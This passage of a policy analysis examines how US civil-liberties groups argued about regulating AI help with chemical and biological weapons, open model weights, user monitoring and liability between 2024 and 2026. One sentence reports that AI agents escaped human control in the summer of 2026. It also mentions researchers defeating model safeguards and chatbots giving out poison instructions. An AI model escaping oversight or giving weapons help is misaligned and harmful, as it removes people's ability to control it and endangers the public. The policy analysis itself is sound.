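EFF based all of these arguments on policy rather than the First Amendment, and a legislature could answer most of them by rewriting the bill.

The bill's list of hazardous capabilities included help with chemical and biological weapons that cause mass casualties. EFF did not object to that item, only to the open-ended category at the end of the list. EFF also asked why the bill left out behavior that users had requested. This was a real gap, since a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon normally does so because that person asked. EFF did not say in the letter whether it would have accepted a bill limited to weapons, with clear definitions and no criminal penalties. Legislators removed the criminal penalties that August, a month before the governor vetoed the bill.

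### CDT on weapons and open weights

A day after EFF's letter, CDT sent comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a U.S. Commerce Department agency that was studying whether the government should restrict open weights. CDT (2024) wrote that "no one has yet clearly demonstrated a marginal risk" of people using AI models to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

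CDT's first argument was that the information was already public. It quoted the Justice Department's 1997 finding that anyone could easily get instructions for such weapons, and relied on the small RAND and OpenAI experiments of early 2024. CDT acknowledged that nobody had published comparable research on chemical weapons, but thought it reasonable to assume similar results.

That assumption was only a guess. A California Assembly committee analysis of a later bill cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design AI system to favor toxic molecules. It proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. The system was a specialized tool rather than a chatbot, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. CDT had itself warned that small specialized models could be at least as harmful as large general ones.

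CDT also argued that would-be attackers mainly lack materials and equipment rather than information. It cited a paper by an analyst at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risks from AI. The analyst concluded that malicious people with few resources could not produce a biological threat agent. The later study of novices' mistakes in Active Site's laboratory trial makes this less certain, because many novices had the materials but still lacked good advice.

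CDT therefore wanted the government to pay more attention to laboratories, suppliers and companies that make DNA to order. It noted that only one of six proposals from experts at a Rockefeller Foundation meeting was about keeping dangerous information out of AI models' answers. Controls on laboratories and suppliers restrict no speech, which makes them attractive to a free-speech group. They would have to differ from weapon to weapon, though, since screening DNA orders would do nothing to stop someone making nerve gas.

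CDT conceded that a developer cannot recall open weights, repair them after release or monitor the people who use them, but it pointed out that researchers had defeated the safeguards on closed models too. However, the company that runs a closed model can respond to a failure, as Microsoft did in CDT's own example when it tightened its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift.

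The comments also contain a guide to writing AI rules that could survive a First Amendment challenge. Assuming that courts would treat models and their weights as expressive, CDT ranked the government's options from the most to the least doubtful:

1. A license requirement before release would be a prior restraint. It would almost certainly fail without clear criteria, time limits and prompt review by a judge.
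2. A disclosure requirement would be easier to defend if it covered only uncontroversial facts, applied only to commercial developers, or required a report to a regulator instead of the public.
3. A requirement to assess and manage risks would be safer if it concerned how a model functions rather than what the model may say.
4. Rules for particular uses, such as hiring and lending, would raise the fewest problems. So would prosecuting people who use models to commit crimes.

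CDT admitted that weights are not code and that nobody can read them directly, and compared them to a very complex database. But it thought weights were arguably more expressive than encryption software, because people can use them to produce a vast range of text and images. The federal appeals court that ruled on gun-printing files in 2026 would probably want a developer to support that claim with facts about its own model.

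CDT warned that there would be serious constitutional questions if the government made developers meet or publish benchmarks on "scientific knowledge that is undesirable but that publishers have a right to distribute". A test that scores a model's answers to questions about dangerous viruses could fit that description. A trial that measures whether volunteers do better at a laboratory task with the model's help seems legally safer, because it measures an effect on people rather than the content of the model's answers.

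CDT treated its conclusion about weapons as open to revision. It asked NTIA to consider how the government could find out if an open model came to pose "material marginal risks", and to decide then what to do. The evidence has changed since, most clearly with Zhang and colleagues' trial of novices using AI, so opponents of a new weapons rule should not cite CDT's 2024 position as a judgment about the current evidence.

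### What the other groups told NTIA

The ACLU (2024) joined other civil-rights and technology groups in comments that focused on discrimination. Their examples included tenant-screening software that confused people with similar names, and a hospital algorithm that was less likely to refer Black patients for care than equally ill white patients. The coalition favored openness because it can help independent auditors find such faults. It wanted audits before and after a system is put to use, and said a system should be withdrawn if its risks were unacceptable and could not practicably be reduced.

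That demanding standard shows that the ACLU has no objection in principle to testing AI before use. But the coalition was discussing systems that decide who gets a home, a job or medical care. A tenant's risk score is not information that a reader has asked for, so the coalition's standard is weak evidence of what the ACLU would want for a chatbot's answers about chemistry.

Public Knowledge was more concerned with general-purpose tools. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024) distinguished them from tools that are dangerous because of their intended purpose. For example, a program that repairs software flaws needs much the same abilities as one that exploits them, and its developer can plan for that. A language model, by contrast, can be misused because it is good at language in general. Public Knowledge did not want the government to burden general-purpose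 tools just because somebody might misuse them, and preferred rules that encourage responsible development or "directly target bad actors".

It quoted the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues that nobody knows how to build a computer that will run every program except the ones we dislike. The closest anyone can get, he says, is a computer with spyware on it. His argument only partly fits AI models, because developers can train them to refuse some requests without spying on the user. But this training is unreliable. Some ChatGPT users have received instructions for poisons, and companies add monitoring partly to make up for such failures.

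Public Knowledge recommended combining industry-specific regulators with an expert authority on AI. It also suggested some liability protection for developers of open models that passed testing and certification.

Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) wrote *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* for the institute, which is part of a Washington think tank. They weighed open models against five policy goals: cybersecurity, foreign policy, transparency, economic health and community control. They did not give weapons a separate heading. They concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, and warned that loose talk of "safety" could become a "bogeyman" that led officials to overstate those risks. They wanted regulators to identify measurable harms and apply the same rules to open and closed models.

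They also advised against sweeping rules based on vague or very narrow security risks. Weapons assistance is a narrow risk, so their advice would count against restricting all open models because of it, but not against a rule limited to that risk.

CDT, Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute also signed a joint letter that week, along with dozens of other groups and academics, urging the Commerce Secretary to protect openness in AI. NTIA largely took the approach they wanted, concluding in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time. It did not rule out later restrictions, and recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks so it would be ready to act.

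### Positions since 2024

California's second attempt, SB 53, addressed several of EFF's objections. It had no criminal penalties for a mistaken safety assessment, capped civil penalties at $1 million per violation, and left out the rule on identifying customers. It also kept CalCompute. The California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists none of the nine groups as registered supporters or opponents. Some smaller privacy groups, including Oakland Privacy and the Public Interest Privacy Center, registered their support, and the registered opponents were business associations. Groups can take a position without registering it, so the nine may have taken positions that the list doesn't show.

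It is also unclear where the nine stand on New York's RAISE Act, the federal FRONTIER Act and the proposed limits on biological data. EFF and CDT have been much clearer that states should be allowed to regulate AI. In a letter opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, EFF accused the ban's supporters of favoring "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". CDT argued that a moratorium on state laws would expose millions of Americans to the "unpredictable safety risks" of poorly governed AI. Neither group was discussing weapons, but both defended the states' power to pass laws like SB 53.

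Of the nine groups, Public Knowledge has come closest to the safety advocates' position. On September 16, 2026, it signed a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that lobbies for AI safety rules. The signatories said the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They asked Congress to let the government set mandatory safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to do more. Other signatories included Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, but none of the remaining eight groups signed.

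The letter does not mention biological or chemical weapons. Its main evidence was the summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped human control, along with accounts from whistleblowers. Public Knowledge had already recommended an expert regulator in 2024, so signing the letter was only a partial reversal. The group mostly changed its view of how serious the danger is.

The day before, the ACLU (2026) had urged senators to remove a provision from a cryptocurrency bill that would let companies seek exemptions from financial regulations for AI experiments. Jina John, its senior policy counsel on AI, noted that AI leaders were "warning of catastrophic risks" and asking Congress for regulation. She cited those warnings to argue against weakening existing privacy and civil rights protections, but didn't say whether the ACLU shared those concerns or what it would do about weapons.

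EFF's clearest recent statement of what it wants from AI rules came in June 2026, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic shut off all access to comply. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) wrote for EFF that AI policy should respond to real-world risk, reflect how the technology works and be "no more burdensome than necessary to protect the public". They thought the controls met none of these requirements, partly because rival models had similar abilities and faced only a voluntary review.

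A narrow rule on weapons assistance could meet that standard, though EFF was writing about computer security and did not say so. EFF's comparison with rival models would be a poor guide to an industry-wide rule, because every developer could make the same comparison.

### The groups that argue mainly about speech

FIRE objects to regulating chatbots to protect adults from bad ideas or bad advice. It wrote that adulthood includes "the freedom to err" and compared calls for chatbot regulation to campus speech codes. The argument is strongest when the person who makes the mistake is also the one harmed by it. It does not fit a person who wants to poison a reservoir, because the harm would fall on other people, and FIRE did not claim otherwise.

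FIRE's 2026 article on liability comes closer to the subject. In it, Tone accepted that a lawsuit is stronger when a chatbot coaches someone through a specific crime. That concession concerns particular users whose plans are apparent, and it leaves open what FIRE would think of a law requiring chatbots to refuse certain questions from everyone.

At TechFreedom, Barthold has defended readers' right to receive AI output and opposed making developers liable for everything their models produce. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, his colleague Jung (2026) discussed whether federal law should override state AI laws. He described how the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, after which the state agreed not to enforce it for the time being. That law was about discrimination by automated systems, so the case doesn't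 show TechFreedom's view on weapons.

The Cato Institute joined FIRE in a brief supporting Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon. Its argument would protect a developer's decision to refuse weapons assistance, but Cato could still believe that the government may sometimes require such a refusal.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank based at Vanderbilt University, is concerned with more than the First Amendment. In October 2025 it published a study of how governments' and private companies' rules for AI affect free expression (The Future of Free Speech, 2025). A group that takes this approach could criticize a company's voluntary refusals as well as a law. It may not object to refusals about weapons, though, since few people who want chatbots to discuss controversial opinions also want them to explain how to make a nerve agent.

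| Group | Statement | Date | Position relevant to weapons assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT comments to NTIA | March 2024 | No marginal risk clearly shown at that time; prefers controls on materials and narrow rules based on evidence |
| EFF | EFF letter on SB 1047 | March 2024 | Supports risk assessment; opposes vague terms, criminal penalties and customer identification |
| EFF | Noble and McSherry on export controls | June 2026 | Rules should respond to real risk and burden people no more than necessary; about hacking |
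| Public Knowledge | Garcia and colleagues, comments to NTIA | March 2024 | Do not burden general-purpose tools because of possible misuse |
| Public Knowledge | Joint letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation | September 2026 | Wants mandatory safety standards and audits; does not mention these weapons |
| ACLU | ACLU coalition comments to NTIA | March 2024 | Concentrates on discrimination; position on weapons unclear |
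| Open Technology Institute | Trivedi and Meysenburg, comments to NTIA | March 2024 | Benefits of open models outweigh risks; wants specific harms and common rules |
| FIRE | Tone's article on liability | 2026 | Accepts that claims are stronger when a chatbot coaches a specific crime |
| TechFreedom | Barthold on AI and free speech; Jung on state laws | 2026 | Opposes broad liability for developers; position on weapons unclear |
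| Cato Institute | Joint brief for Anthropic | 2026 | Defends a developer's right to decide what its model refuses; position on weapons unclear |
| The Future of Free Speech | The Future of Free Speech report | October 2025 | Studies public and private limits on AI expression; position on weapons unclear |

### Punishing the user instead of the tool

Some of the groups' objections to AI rules are much stronger against general safety laws than against a rule on weapons assistance. One of the oldest objections is that the law should punish people who misuse a tool rather than restrict the tool. EFF and Public Knowledge made versions of this argument in 2024, and CDT pointed out that prosecuting users raises hardly any constitutional problem. In the 1990s, the ACLU similarly argued that conspiracy law made a new statute on bomb-making instructions unnecessary.

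Making or possessing a biological or chemical weapon is already a serious crime, and the police can act before an attack, as they did with the Minnesota group that had ricin. Existing law is usually enough for ordinary crimes. If a chatbot helps someone write a fraudulent letter, a court can punish the writer and order them to repay the victim.

A weapon that could kill thousands is different because punishment comes too late and may not deter someone who expects to die. A plotter who asks a chatbot also avoids the risk of asking a human expert who might report him. Safety advocates therefore want developers to take precautions before anyone misuses a model, and for this kind of weapon they have the stronger case.

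EFF's phishing example is more useful here than its general point about users. A question about growing a virus can be like a phishing email, because the same answer may help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack. But complete instructions for making and releasing a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and developers can refuse to give them while still discussing chemistry. EFF's argument is therefore much weaker against a rule on complete weapons instructions than against a rule on biology questions in general.

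### Clear rules and present harms

EFF's complaint about vagueness would be easier to answer in a law limited to weapons, because legislators can define a biological weapon far more precisely than "unsafe behavior". Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also put numbers on the deaths or damage they cover. Defining the help is harder. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance", but in Amazon's study instruction of that quality did not improve the science in people's chemical plans. A definition can therefore be clear enough for experts to apply and still fail to identify the answers that make an attack more likely.

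Safety advocates can reply that a very exact definition would soon be out of date, and that a regulator could revise detailed standards faster than a legislature. This is reasonable, but leaving the standards to a regulator gives it more power over what models may output. Publishing a list of covered weapons and letting developers get an official answer in doubtful cases would reduce this problem.

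EFF's objection that catastrophic risks distract from present harms can justify spending less time on a weapons bill, but it does not show that the bill would do any damage. The ACLU's coalition had good reason to tell NTIA about people who were already losing homes and medical care because of faulty software. Legislators can deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks, and several groups that work mainly on consumer protection or children's safety signed the September 2026 letter about catastrophic risk.

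There is also less reason now to treat weapons assistance as purely speculative. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) noted that several AI companies had warned that year of increased biological risks from their models. It concluded that publishing safety plans and test results, as SB 53 requires, was not enough. However, the companies issued those warnings largely as precautions.

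### The cost to open models

CDT, Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute feared that safety rules would harm open models and leave a few large companies in control. CDT thought those companies would then decide "what knowledge and expression is allowed". This would be a serious loss, since researchers, small businesses and people who distrust the large companies use open models.

A rule on weapons assistance could avoid most of this harm by restricting only models that give far more help than what those people can already download. Developers would have to test each model before release to learn whether the rule applies. Safety advocates want such tests because nobody can recall a model once it is released, a point CDT had already conceded.

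The common rules that the Open Technology Institute has requested would not remove every disadvantage for developers of open models. If a law required all developers to monitor users for signs of a weapons plot, companies with closed models could comply but developers of open models could not. A common duty to test for weapons assistance before release would be fairer, because both kinds of developer can do this.

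### Records of who asked

EFF objected to the customer-identification rule in SB 1047 partly over privacy and partly over the state's power to demand records. The rule applied to people renting very large amounts of computing power, mostly to train models, so it would have given the state almost no information about a person who asked a finished chatbot how to make a poison.

A rule against weapons assistance could therefore be more intrusive than the one EFF opposed. Someone would have to examine conversations or check the credentials of people who want help with sensitive biology, and either would create records of lawful research and private curiosity. A student might avoid asking about anthrax if she thought the police would see her question.

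Safety advocates can point out that plots will go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. OpenAI found hundreds of users asking about poisons and biological weapons only because it was monitoring their conversations. This is a good argument for some monitoring by companies, but it doesn't justify giving officials unrestricted access to the results. A law could require officials to get a warrant except in an emergency, and require companies to delete records of innocent questions quickly. That would answer EFF's complaint that SB 1047 was unclear about when the state could demand information, though some people would still object to companies reading their conversations.

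### Who should decide what a model refuses

The groups distrust both the companies that build AI models and the officials who would regulate them. EFF has criticized rich companies that want to write their own rules, but it also has many complaints about the government. In June its analyst Guariglia (2026) told a House subcommittee that the rapid adoption of AI by intelligence agencies and the military raised doubts about whether they were meeting their civil-liberties obligations. EFF has also warned that, without First Amendment protection, officials could ban chatbots for criticizing the administration.

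Safety advocates share the distrust of companies but draw the opposite conclusion. The signatories of the September 2026 letter said that AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", so the government should set them. If companies alone decide, a competitor can gain customers by refusing fewer requests, and the public must rely on voluntary promises. It is hard to argue that the seller should make the final decision about weapons that could kill thousands of people who never used the product.

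But the treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows that it is reasonable to fear officials. A court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's sanctions against the company, but in June the administration imposed the export controls. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) described the controls as part of an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight over frontier AI". EFF saw the sanctions and the controls as parts of a campaign against one company. Even if the security concern behind the controls was genuine, an official with broad emergency powers could use a real danger as an excuse to punish a critic.

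The conditions CDT set for licensing in 2024 suggest a way to limit that risk. If the same conditions applied to weapons assistance, officials could act against a model that gave dangerous help, but they would have to explain to a court what the danger was and why the same rule did not apply to a rival's model.
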